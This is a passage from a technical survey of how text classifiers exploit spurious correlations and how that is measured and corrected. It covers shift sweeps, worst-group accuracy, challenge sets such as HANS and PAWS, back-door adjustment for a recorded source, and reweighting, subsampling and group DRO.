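- The area under the shift curve (AUSC) is the average score over the sweep: ∫ s(α) d(log α) / (log a − log b), with the integral running from log b to log a.
- The adjusted integral is ∫ |s_ID − s(α)| d(log α) / (log a − log b) + (1 − s_ID). It adds the average departure from the in-distribution score to the shortfall of that score from 1, so lower is better.

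| Measure | Follows the tag | Uses only the wording | Always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Robustness slope (log₁₀) | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| AUSC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted integral | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A predictor that always answers "positive" has a perfectly flat slope but is useless, and real models can come close to this. Sheng and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on their balanced data. On hospital notes from the MIMIC database, one method had a slope of 0.010 but an average AUPRC of only 0.526. On online comments, the same method had a slope of 0.029 and an average AUPRC of 0.552, while another method had a steeper slope of 0.073 but averaged 0.847.

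AUSC penalises the useless predictor but gives it 0.50, the same score as the predictor that follows the tag, so AUSC should be reported with the in-distribution and OOD scores. The adjusted integral provides little information beyond AUSC. It equals exactly 1 − AUSC if a model never scores higher than it does at the training ratio, and the sum of the two measures is between 1.00 and 1.08 in every setting that Sheng and colleagues report.

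Slopes can be compared only if they come from identical sweeps. Fitting the line to only the three middle rows of the running example raises the tag-follower's slope from 0.44 to 0.54. The slope also depends on the overall share of positive examples. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers to detect drug abuse in SHAC, a set of clinical notes from two institutions. When 48% of the notes were positive, the slope was 0.044 for a classifier using Sentence-BERT representations and 0.024 for one using Llama 2. When 72% were positive, the slopes were 0.028 and 0.013.

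The direction of the shift can matter even more. Sheng and colleagues found that one method's out-of-distribution score on SHAC was 0.864 after training at a ratio of 0.2, but 0.581 after training at a ratio of 5. Tan and colleagues trained in only one direction but advise simulating shifts in both.

### Worst-group accuracy

A group here is a combination of a label and a value of the spurious variable, such as positive reviews with a negative tag. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In the running example, the predictor that uses the wording has a worst-group accuracy of 80%. The predictor that follows the tag has 0%, because it gets every review wrong when the tag disagrees with the label.

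Resampling changes how common the groups are but not the texts in them. If a model's average accuracy is A on the two groups where tag and label agree, and D on the two where they disagree, its accuracy at agreement rate r is

rA + (1 − r)D.

A practitioner who has measured accuracy on all four groups can therefore calculate the whole accuracy curve without running a sweep. Yu and colleagues' BERT scores for tagged reviews fit this formula well. The scores at 90% and 10% agreement (91.4 and 37.8) give an A of about 98 and a D of about 31, so the formula predicts 64.6 at 50% agreement, close to the reported 64.8. A sweep is still useful for scores such as AUPRC, which are not averages over groups.

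The formula also affects how to interpret one of Tan and colleagues' main findings, that in-distribution worst-group accuracy did not predict worst-group accuracy under shift, while log α predicted it well (R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on three datasets). If their groups combined label and source, worst-group accuracy would be the same at every ratio, apart from sampling noise, so they presumably group by source alone. A model can then score well on both sources by learning which label is common in each.

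Tan and colleagues suggest using the fitted line to estimate a deployed model's performance from the shift ratio of incoming data. This requires recent labels to calculate P(Y|Z).

### Fixed challenge sets

Some shortcuts are hard to study by resampling because the data contain too few counterexamples. In the inference dataset MNLI, sentence pairs are usually entailments when the second sentence uses only words from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They built the challenge set HANS to break the correlation between word overlap and entailment.

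HANS targets three versions of the shortcut. A model may assume that a sentence entails anything made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause or phrase within it. A model using the second version, for example, would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose words that make every sentence plausible, and verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. Since HANS only distinguishes entailment from non-entailment, "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

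BERT and three other models trained on MNLI were nearly always right when the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10% when it failed. An overall score near 50% would have hidden this pattern, so the two halves of the test need separate scores. Results also vary between templates. BERT scored 39% on one with joined subjects ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist") and 0% on one that swapped subject and object.

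PAWS breaks a similar link between word overlap and paraphrase. In Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing, 80% of the pairs with identical words are paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used a program to rearrange the words of real sentences, so that "flights from New York to Florida" might become "flights from Florida to New York", and kept only the results that a language model scored as natural. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, five raters judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

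Rearranging a sentence's words usually changes its meaning, so Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases to the Wikipedia portion by translating sentences into German and back. The finished dataset, PAWS, has 108,463 pairs. BERT fine-tuned on the Quora data scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora sentences. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so the model did little better than one that labels every pair a paraphrase.

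FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that labels each claim by whether the accompanying evidence supports it, refutes it, or is insufficient. The annotators often made false claims by adding negation, so the claim alone is a strong clue to its label. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model given only the claim scored 79.1% at distinguishing supported from refuted claims, compared with 92.2% for a model also given the evidence.

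Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, built FEVER-Symmetric to remove this clue. For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. If the original claim and evidence both call Tim Roth an English actor, the new ones call him American. Pairing the English claim with the American evidence, and the American claim with the English evidence, gives two more pairs with the opposite label. In the resulting 956 pairs, each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims and 58.3% on the symmetric pairs. Two annotators who checked 285 pairs agreed with the labels 94% of the time, so labelling errors explain little of the drop.

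CivilComments-WILDS, from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), changes the scoring instead of the examples. It contains about 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities, and the training and test comments come from different articles. Because classifiers tend to treat mentions of some identities as signs of toxicity, the score is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups. Each identity has two groups, one for the toxic comments that mention it and one for the non-toxic comments that do. A comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups.

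About 8% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that never predicts toxicity is right 92% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a comparison in which standard fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. Chance also biases the lowest of 16 scores downwards. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on every group and each group had 100 test examples, its lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 73%.

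The table shows the score from guessing on each set. Depending on the set, the shortcut is to treat word overlap as entailment or paraphrase, judge the claim without the evidence, or treat every mention of an identity as toxic.

| Test set | Always following the shortcut | Always doing the opposite | Flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| PAWS, Quora | 31.3% | 68.7% | 50% |
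| PAWS, Wikipedia | 44.2% | 55.8% | 50% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CivilComments-WILDS, worst group | 0% | 0% | About 50% |

A rise from 33% to 60% on the Quora part of PAWS would thus leave a model worse than one that never answers "paraphrase".

### Artificial and natural shifts

A sweep changes only the correlation, whereas real shifts usually change other things too. Inserting the spurious variable as a token, as in the tagged reviews, makes the test even more artificial, because a method that learns to ignore one conspicuous token may not handle the more diffuse differences between real websites. Challenge sets have a similar weakness. A model can improve on HANS by learning its templates, and a good score doesn't show whether the model avoids shortcuts that HANS doesn't test.

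Natural shifts are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023), in *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, measured how training and test data differed in eleven tasks. When the test reviews came from a different group of Amazon products, average length differed by about 60 words and readability changed, but the label proportions did not. When stance detection was tested across social media, news and debates, meaning, length and label proportions all changed considerably. If a debiased model did better on the stance data, the score alone would not show whether it had stopped using a confounder or merely handled long texts better.

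A sweep can therefore show whether a method works as its causal argument implies, while a natural shift can show whether that matters in practice. Practitioners with data from a later period or another site should run both tests.

### Choosing settings without knowing the shift

Debiasing methods have settings to tune, such as the strength λ of an invariance penalty. Tuning them on the shifted test would use information that isn't available before deployment. Researchers usually draw validation data from the training distribution instead and keep the setting with the best score on the worst-performing group.

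In the running example, a model that follows the tag has an average validation accuracy of 90%, compared with 80% for a model that follows the wording. Worst-group accuracy reverses the ranking, with 0% for the tag and 80% for the wording, even though the validation set has the same correlation as the training set. This estimate is noisy because each of the two groups where the tag and the label disagree has only about 100 of the 2,000 validation reviews, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

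The rule fails if the groups are defined only by source, because a model that follows the tag is 90% accurate on each site. Sheng and colleagues select by source but avoid this problem by using AUPRC. All reviews from one site have the same tag, so a model that relies on the tag cannot rank those reviews. On the site with 10% positive reviews, its AUPRC is only about 0.1.

The validation data also has to include the spurious variable. As *Change is Hard* (2023) points out, without it the rule reduces to worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on the two labels. The predictor that follows the tag scores 90% on both labels, so the rule would select it again. Recording the source of a few hundred validation examples is therefore worthwhile even when the training set lacks this information.

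Sheng and colleagues measured how much tuning on the shifted test data would help. On SHAC, with a training ratio of 5, it improved the adjusted integral of each of their three methods by 0.03 or 0.04, while the best two methods differed by only 0.02. Tuning only one of those two this way could easily reverse their order. A later section examines gains that disappear under fair selection.

Tan and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy, and repeated it with five random seeds. They also checked whether standard fine-tuning produces a robust checkpoint that better selection could find. The model's accuracy under reversed correlation did not approach its in-distribution accuracy at any point in training, so even a practitioner who could see the shifted test would not have found a good checkpoint.

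## Adjusting for a recorded confounder with the back-door formula

If a dataset records where each training text came from, a model can use the source openly during training and do without it at prediction time. The back-door formula gives the prediction:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z)

For each possible source z, the model predicts the label as if the text had come from z. The formula averages these predictions, weighting each by its source's share of the training data, p(z), whereas an ordinary classifier in effect weights them by p(z|x), the probability of the source given the text.

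This average equals the effect of setting x if Z satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that the text not affect Z and that Z block every path between text and label that has an arrow into the text. It holds if Z affects both text and label, the text affects the label, and nothing else links the text and label. It fails if the label causes the text, because the arrow from label to text is then a path into the text that Z does not block.

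Landeiro and Culotta adapted the formula to text in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). They don't claim to measure a causal effect, and they remark that it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to have a label. They use the formula to build a classifier that keeps working when P(Y|Z) changes, so they have to show its value by experiment.

Their procedure has four steps:

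1. Add one feature per source to every training text. The feature for the text's own source has the value v, and the others are 0.
2. Train a classifier on the text features and the source features together, which gives p(y|x,z). Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss and so discourages large ones.
3. Count each source's share of the training data, which gives p(z).
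4. For a new text, fill in each source in turn and average the predictions using those shares. Nobody needs to know the text's real source.

With several confounders, z becomes a combination of values. In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta count how often each combination occurs, which works for two confounders and several thousand texts. Ten yes-or-no confounders would have 1,024 combinations, and most labelled datasets are too small to estimate reliably how often each one occurs. Alternatively, one can assume that the confounders are independent and multiply their individual frequencies, or model them in pairs.

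### The formula applied to the two websites

In the running example, let x be a review's wording and z its source tag, and suppose the classifier receives them separately. Half the reviews carry each tag, so the formula gives equal weight to the classifier's predictions under the two tags.

| Wording | Prediction with a positive tag | Prediction with a negative tag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
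| Negative | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The decision now follows the wording in both rows, so accuracy is 80% however often tag and label agree. But the classifier is underconfident. It gives reviews with positive wording a 64% probability of being positive, when 80% of them are. In this example the label causes the text, since satisfied customers write positive reviews. These customers also gather on one site, so 74% of reviews with positive wording have a positive tag. Weighting the two predictions by 0.74 and 0.26 gives the correct 0.80. Weighting them equally loses some of the information the wording gives about the customer's opinion.

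The lost confidence can change the classifier's decisions if one source is rarer. Suppose only 20% of reviews come from the mostly favourable site and nothing else about the sites changes. The average for positive wording is then 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.44, so the classifier labels every review "negative", although 58% of those with positive wording are positive. When the label comes before the text, a practitioner should therefore choose the decision threshold on validation data instead of assuming 0.5.

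Deleting the tag and training on the wording alone would also have given 80% accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. The adjustment is meant for traces of the source that nobody can delete, such as differences in vocabulary between two sites.

### How the source feature takes weight from its proxies

Landeiro and Culotta use undertraining to explain why one or two extra features can matter among thousands of words. When a regularised model has one highly predictive feature, it gives smaller weights to other features that carry the same information. Adding the source as a feature deliberately uses this effect to reduce the weights of words that reveal the source.

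The review example shows how this depends on v. The source multiplies the odds of a label by 9, which adds or subtracts 2.2 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. The wording adds or subtracts 1.39. Suppose that k words in the text reveal the source perfectly. We code each word as +1 or −1, and the source as a single feature equal to +v or −v. The training data fix the total contribution of the k words and the source feature at 2.2, but not how the model divides it between them. A weak L2 penalty picks the division with the smallest sum of squared weights, in which the words contribute k/(k + v²) of the total.

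| Words that reveal the source | Share left on the words, v = 1 | v = 10 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Averaging over z cancels only the part of the source's effect that the model assigned to the source feature. The part assigned to the words that reveal the source still affects the prediction, and it outweighs the wording if it exceeds 1.39, or 63% of the total. With 100 revealing words and v = 1, it exceeds this threshold, so the adjusted classifier still follows the source. Raising v to 10 makes the classifier follow the wording.

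Landeiro and Culotta found a similar dependence on v when they predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Under a large shift, accuracy was low for v below 0.1, then rose by about 15 points and began to level off at v = 10. As the explanation predicts, words associated with gender, such as "bestie" and "makeup", ended up with weights near zero, while the weights of words associated with the cities, such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers", shrank only a little.

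A practitioner can choose v without seeing the future shift. Landeiro and Culotta resample the training data into many pairs of tuning and validation sets, with correlations between label and confounder ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. They pick the v that maximizes the average F1 score minus a multiple of its standard deviation. On the Twitter data, this selected v = 10 when the two terms had equal weight, 5 when the average had more weight, and 50 when the standard deviation had more.

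### The original experiments

The Twitter data covered 6,000 users, with equal numbers for each combination of city and gender. Landeiro and Culotta represented each user by the presence or absence of about 22,000 words. They resampled the training and test sets to vary the proportion of men who lived in New York from 10% to 90% in each.

Plain logistic regression's accuracy fell from about 85% to 60% as the correlation reversed. With v = 10, the adjusted model was about 20 points better than plain regression under large shifts and at most about 2 points worse when there was no shift. With v = 1, it gained only about 5 points.

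Subsampling is a much simpler method that discards training examples until all combinations of label and confounder are equally common. It matched the adjusted model under large shifts but did worse when the correlation changed little. It also did poorly on a second task, predicting the sentiment of IMDb film reviews with the horror genre as the confounder. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so subsampling discarded most of the data and scored about ten points below the other methods. When some combinations are rare, the adjustment's main advantage over subsampling is that it uses every example.

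Landeiro and Culotta also tried predicting the label and confounder jointly, then summing the probabilities over the confounder. This did up to 30 points worse than the adjustment on Twitter. They suggest that the joint model needed more data than they had. But even with unlimited data, the sum Σ_z p(y,z|x) equals p(y|x), the unadjusted prediction, so there was no reason to expect it to be robust.

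Across 32 sizes of shift in the Twitter and IMDb tasks, the adjusted model was significantly better than plain regression at 19, worse at 8 and indistinguishable at 5. Most of the losses came where training and test data were similar, as expected of a method that gives up a useful clue.

In the 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta also tested a shift that arose naturally rather than through resampling. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, and the confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on periods up to August 2016. The correlation between topic and party drifted by as much as 0.4. As the drift increased, the F1 score of plain regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64, and at the largest drift the adjusted model scored about 8 points higher. Vocabulary and news also changed over those years, but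 the adjusted model's advantage grew with the drift in the correlation.

Adjusting for a variable that barely affects the text can hurt performance. On Yelp reviews with two confounders, adjusting for the type of business and its location improved F1 by up to 15% and never lowered it by more than 2%. When Landeiro and Culotta replaced location with the reviewer's gender, the adjusted model did slightly worse than plain regression whenever gender was the variable that shifted. The reviews barely reflected gender, since a classifier trained to predict it from the text reached an F1 of only 0.64. A confounder with almost no effect on the text causes almost no omitted variable bias, so adding gender as a feature only gave the model another way to overfit.

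The recorded values also need to be accurate. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* shows that the gain from adjustment shrinks steadily as random errors in those values increase.

### Clinical notes from two institutions

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* applied the same procedure to detecting drug abuse in the clinical notes in SHAC. The notes come from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW) and intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. Drug abuse appears in 41.1% of the UW notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, probably because the two sites selected notes differently.

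The training sets had 2,000 notes, and 50% of the UW notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive, for a shift ratio of 0.4. The test sets had 500 notes each and covered ratios above and below 0.4. A logistic regression classified the notes from either word presence or Sentence-BERT embeddings, which are fixed vectors of 384 numbers from a pretrained transformer.

| Change in the test data | Word presence | Sentence-BERT |
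|---|---|---|
| More positives from MIMIC (ratio above 0.4) | Adjustment gains 0.02–0.04 AUPRC | Adjustment gains 0.04–0.06 at the far end |
| More positives from UW (ratio below 0.4) | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 | Adjustment loses 0.01–0.02 |

The study treats this asymmetry as an open question about where the method applies. A simple explanation is that UW notes were already more likely to be positive in training, so adding positives from UW strengthens that correlation and a model that uses the source performs better. Adding positives from MIMIC weakens the correlation and eventually reverses it. In the running example, ignoring the tag lowers accuracy whenever tag and label agree more than 80% of the time. There is no reason to adjust for the training correlation if it is expected to become stronger.

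### Sentence-BERT and Llama 2 embeddings

In a follow-up, Ding and colleagues compared more representations, including embeddings from three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 language model. They averaged the vectors that Llama 2 computes for the words of a text and trained a logistic regression on the result. Besides the clinical notes, they used hate speech data from a white supremacist forum and from a collection that annotators had written to challenge classifiers.

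The training sets had a shift ratio of 0.33. When Ding and colleagues trained at a ratio of 3 instead, the results roughly reversed, with performance falling in the opposite direction. This supports the explanation that the adjustment helps when the training correlation weakens, whichever institution that correlation favours.

The table gives the size of the robustness slope before and after adjustment.

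| Data and share of positive examples | Word presence | Sentence-BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, 20% | 0.016 → 0.009 | 0.035 → 0.005 | 0.012 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.002 |
| Clinical notes, 48% | 0.024 → 0.001 | 0.044 → 0.012 | 0.024 → 0.001 | 0.027 → 0.003 |
| Clinical notes, 72% | 0.016 → 0.002 | 0.028 → 0.007 | 0.013 → 0.005 | 0.012 → 0.003 |
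| Hate speech, 44% | 0.041 → 0.002 | 0.040 → 0.013 | 0.039 → 0.017 | 0.040 → 0.021 |

Ding and colleagues describe the effect on Llama 2 as relatively small. That fits the first row, where the smaller Llama 2 model had little slope to remove, but not the second, where the adjustment removed almost all of its slope. The hate speech data are a clearer reason for caution, because in those data the adjustment removed nearly all of the slope for word presence but only about half of it for Llama 2. The larger model was no more robust than the smaller one, with or without adjustment.

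One possible reason is that v was 10 throughout, while the embeddings ranged from 384 to 8,192 numbers per text. If more of these numbers carry traces of the source, the same v takes less weight away from them. Ding and colleagues note that the best v for each size of model is unknown. On hate speech, word presence had the flattest slope after adjustment, meaning its scores were the most stable, but embeddings still scored clearly better.

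### Adjusting while fine-tuning the whole model

Both clinical studies kept the pretrained model frozen and trained only a logistic regression on its output. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the adjustment works in full fine-tuning, where training can also change the features. If the source feature accounts for the correlation early in training, the encoder can't reduce the loss as much by learning the source. But an encoder with a hundred million adjustable weights can also make traces of the source more prominent, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

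Work on neural networks shows that the averaging step matters as much as the training step. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) built a classifier that still used fixed text representations, with one shared encoder and another for each demographic group. A recorded attribute determined which group encoder was used. They tested it on tweets labelled for sentiment, with dialect as the attribute. A standard classifier was 71.6% accurate, and the share of tweets it classified correctly within a label differed by 31.0 points between dialects. Giving the new model the real dialect at test time made it rely on dialect more, which lowered accuracy to 64.8% and widened the gap to 65.2 points. Changing how the trained model used its group encoders at prediction time reduced that reliance, narrowing the gap to 7.1 points with 73.5% accuracy.

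According to the 2023 survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, deep learning researchers usually treat the confounder as a fixed list of values and weight those values equally or by their frequency in the training data. Most of the survey's examples come from computer vision, where the confounder might be a person's habitual facial movements or the objects that tend to appear together in a picture.

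Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, put the back-door sum inside the training loss and updated all of BERT's weights. Their model splits BERT's output into two vectors, one meant to hold what all domains (kinds of review) share and one meant to hold what is specific to each domain. It then makes two predictions from the shared vector. The first uses that vector alone, and the second joins it to a learned vector for each domain in turn and averages the results, as the back-door formula requires. The training loss also includes a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the two predictions' losses.

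The penalty relies on the fact that if the common vector is independent of the domain, then p(z|x) equals p(z), and the adjusted and unadjusted predictions are identical. But the two predictions can also agree when the domain can still be predicted from the vector, so a small penalty is not evidence of independence.

Wang and colleagues trained on reviews of three types of Amazon product and tested on a fourth. Average accuracy was 90.81%, compared with 89.53% for standard fine-tuning and 89.90% for the best competing method. On a more varied set of airline, film, restaurant and product reviews, average accuracy was 90.03%, compared with 88.16% for standard fine-tuning. Most of the Amazon gain depended on the method's domain-specific part. With the adjustment alone, the Amazon average was about 89.65%, only 0.1 points above standard fine-tuning.

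The experiment also provides little evidence about confounding shift. Every domain had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so domain did not correlate with the label and there was no shortcut to remove. The experiment instead tests whether a model transfers to a new kind of product. A direct test would fine-tune the whole model on data where source and label correlate, apply the formula, and vary the correlation over a range, as in the clinical studies.

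### When the text reveals its source

The back-door formula requires p(y|x,z) for every source, including sources that the text could not have come from. If a review contains an Amazon tag, no training example pairs its text with the source Yelp. This violates the condition that statisticians call overlap, or positivity, which requires p(z|x) to be above zero for every source with p(z) above zero.

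The earlier example with k revealing words violates this condition. Every division of the 2.2 between the words and the source feature fits the training data equally well, but the adjusted predictions differ. For a review with positive wording and a negative tag in its text, the prediction is 0.64 if all the weight is on the source feature and 0.31 if it is all on the words. The choice of v and the penalty determine which prediction the model makes. Logistic regression limits the possibilities by assuming that the source adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text. A large neural network has no such restriction, so its prediction for an impossible combination could be almost anything.

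Weak overlap is also a problem, because it makes the adjusted average imprecise. Suppose 1,000 training reviews resemble the new one, 990 from Amazon and ten from Yelp. If the two sites are equally common overall, the ten Yelp reviews determine half of the average. A proportion estimated from ten reviews can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

A confounder does harm to the extent that the text reveals it, as the Yelp experiment with gender showed, but the more the text reveals it, the less the data can support the adjustment. Better encoders may make this worse if they identify the source more reliably. Training the representation to hide the source, as Wang and colleagues try to do, would restore overlap. But by their own proof, the formula would then change nothing, and any improvement would come from the invariant representation.

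A related problem arises when the confounder determines the label. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. In the older parliament, every Liberal was in government and every Conservative was in opposition; in the newer one, the roles were reversed. A model trained only on the older speeches has no example of a Liberal in opposition from which to learn the difference between speaking as a Liberal and speaking as a member of the governing party.

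Landeiro and Culotta therefore added speakers from the newer parliament to the training data a few at a time. With five new speakers, subsampling beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. The adjusted model had overtaken subsampling by 58 speakers and finished about one point ahead. So after an abrupt reversal, it may be better to discard most of the old data until a few dozen new examples are available.

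Before adjusting, a practitioner can train a classifier to predict the source from the text and check its predicted probabilities on held-out examples. If they are all close to the sources' overall shares of the data, the text reveals little about the source and there is little to correct. If nearly all are close to 0 or 1, the adjusted predictions will depend mainly on v and on the form of the model. The data support the formula best when the text gives some indication of its source but similar texts come from both sources.

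Balancing the training data requires only that every label occur with every source. The texts may reveal their source completely, as the tagged reviews do. Tan and colleagues benchmarked methods for this kind of shift and found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

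## Reweighting, balancing or rewriting the training data

A practitioner can change the training data so that the label and confounder are independent, then fine-tune as usual, instead of correcting the model's predictions. The model then gains nothing from learning to identify the confounder, such as the source of a text. This approach suits tasks where the label comes before the text, because balancing can create new correlations when the text comes first.

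### Weights and the effective sample size

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by

w = P(y)P(z) / P(y,z),

which is how common the pair (y, z) would be if label and confounder were independent, divided by how common it is in the data. In the running example, independence would put 25% of the reviews in each combination of label and tag. The two common combinations have 45% each, so their weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. The two rare ones have 5% each, so their weight is 5.

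Among reviews with positive wording and a negative tag, the 400 positive ones now count as 2,000 and the 900 negative ones as 500. The probability of a positive label rises from 0.31 to 0.80, the same as when the tag is positive. The back-door formula gave 0.64 for the same reviews. Reweighting gives the right confidence here because it changes how often each tag occurs with each label without changing the relation between label and wording.

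The cost is variance. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average about as precisely as the weighted ones do. In the running example it is

10,000² / (9,000 × 0.56² + 1,000 × 5²) ≈ 3,600.

Subsampling keeps 500 reviews from each combination, or 2,000 in all. The table shows how both figures fall as the correlation strengthens.

| Agreement of tag and label | Weight of common pairs | Weight of rare pairs | Effective sample after reweighting | Reviews left after subsampling |
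|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 9,600 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 396 | 200 |

Labelling errors make this worse because they are concentrated in the rare groups. If annotators mislabel 2% of the reviews at random, about 180 of the 9,000 common reviews end up in the rare groups, where only 980 correctly labelled reviews remain. Errors then make up about 16% of the rare groups, and each error counts as much as nine common reviews.

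### Why a large network can undo the weights

Reweighting has little effect once a network with enough capacity has memorised the rare examples, because multiplying a loss close to zero by five leaves it close to zero. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using logistic regression. Without regularisation, training on separable data converges to the largest-margin boundary, whatever positive weights the examples have. Reweighting therefore changes the final classifier only if something prevents a perfect fit, such as early stopping or a penalty on large model weights.

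They illustrate this with a simulated task in which a model trained in the standard way relied on a spurious feature and memorised the exceptions, much as in Puli and colleagues' experiment. With reweighting, the model learned the real feature, but its worst-group accuracy fell if training went on too long.

Stopping training early makes reweighting resemble subsampling. Practitioners often implement the weights by drawing rare examples more often. After 10,000 draws in the running example, each rare review has appeared five times on average, but only about 43% of the common ones have appeared at all.

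Subsampling does not depend on regularisation in the same way, because it removes some of the examples that determine the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can lower worst-group error for a maximum-margin linear classifier when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A larger group contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary into the smaller group's region, and making the groups equal in size removes that imbalance.

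### How simple balancing does on text

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also uses recorded groups, but it weights them by difficulty instead of rarity. It looks for the model that minimises

max over g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. During training, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups whose current loss is high. A rare group that the model already handles well therefore gets little extra weight.

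Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, with negation words as the recorded attribute, and on CivilComments, with any mention of an identity as the attribute in training. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, which had standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.0 points.

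| Method | Uses the attribute in training? | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments, balancing the groups did at least as well as group DRO. More than half the gain came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no recorded attribute. Subsampling the classes did badly, perhaps because it can discard most of an already small group.

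On MNLI, balancing the groups added at most two points, while group DRO added more than ten. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the negation shortcut is too mild for balancing to help much. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn other clues anyway. Subsampling leaves about 9,100 of the 206,000 pairs, and early-stopped reweighting also uses only part of the data. They illustrate their explanation with only one hand-picked sentence pair, so the cause remains uncertain, but the gap between balancing and group DRO is far larger than the variation between runs.

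The recorded attribute mattered most for choosing settings. Averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets, the best method that trained without the attribute scored 4.3 points lower than the best method that trained with it. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy, as practitioners without recorded groups would have to, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

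Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. One pass over the data took about 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO. When they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, group reweighting 12 and group DRO 10.3. But Landeiro and Culotta found on the IMDb reviews that subsampling is a poor choice when some groups are very small.

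### Estimating the weights from a first model's errors

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) reweights data without a recorded confounder. It weights each example by 1/(K × P(z|y)), where K is the number of values the spurious variable z can take. When these values are equally common overall, as in the running example, the weights are again 0.56 and 5.

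They estimate the missing probabilities in two stages:

1. Fine-tune BERT with the usual loss and a penalty on correlations between the features in its last layer, so that real and spurious clues end up in separate features.
2. Within each class, treat the training examples that this model gets right as the common group and its errors as the rare group. Then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with weights based on the sizes of the groups.

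The estimate depends on the first model relying on the shortcut. In the running example, if the first model relies on the tag, its errors are exactly the 1,000 rare reviews, and the weights are correct. If it relies on the wording, its errors are the 2,000 reviews with misleading wording. The resulting weights of 0.63 and 2.5 make the wording independent of the label but leave the tag 90% reliable, so the retrained layer learns to rely on the tag. A first model that fits all its training data makes no errors, so its errors can't be used to form groups.

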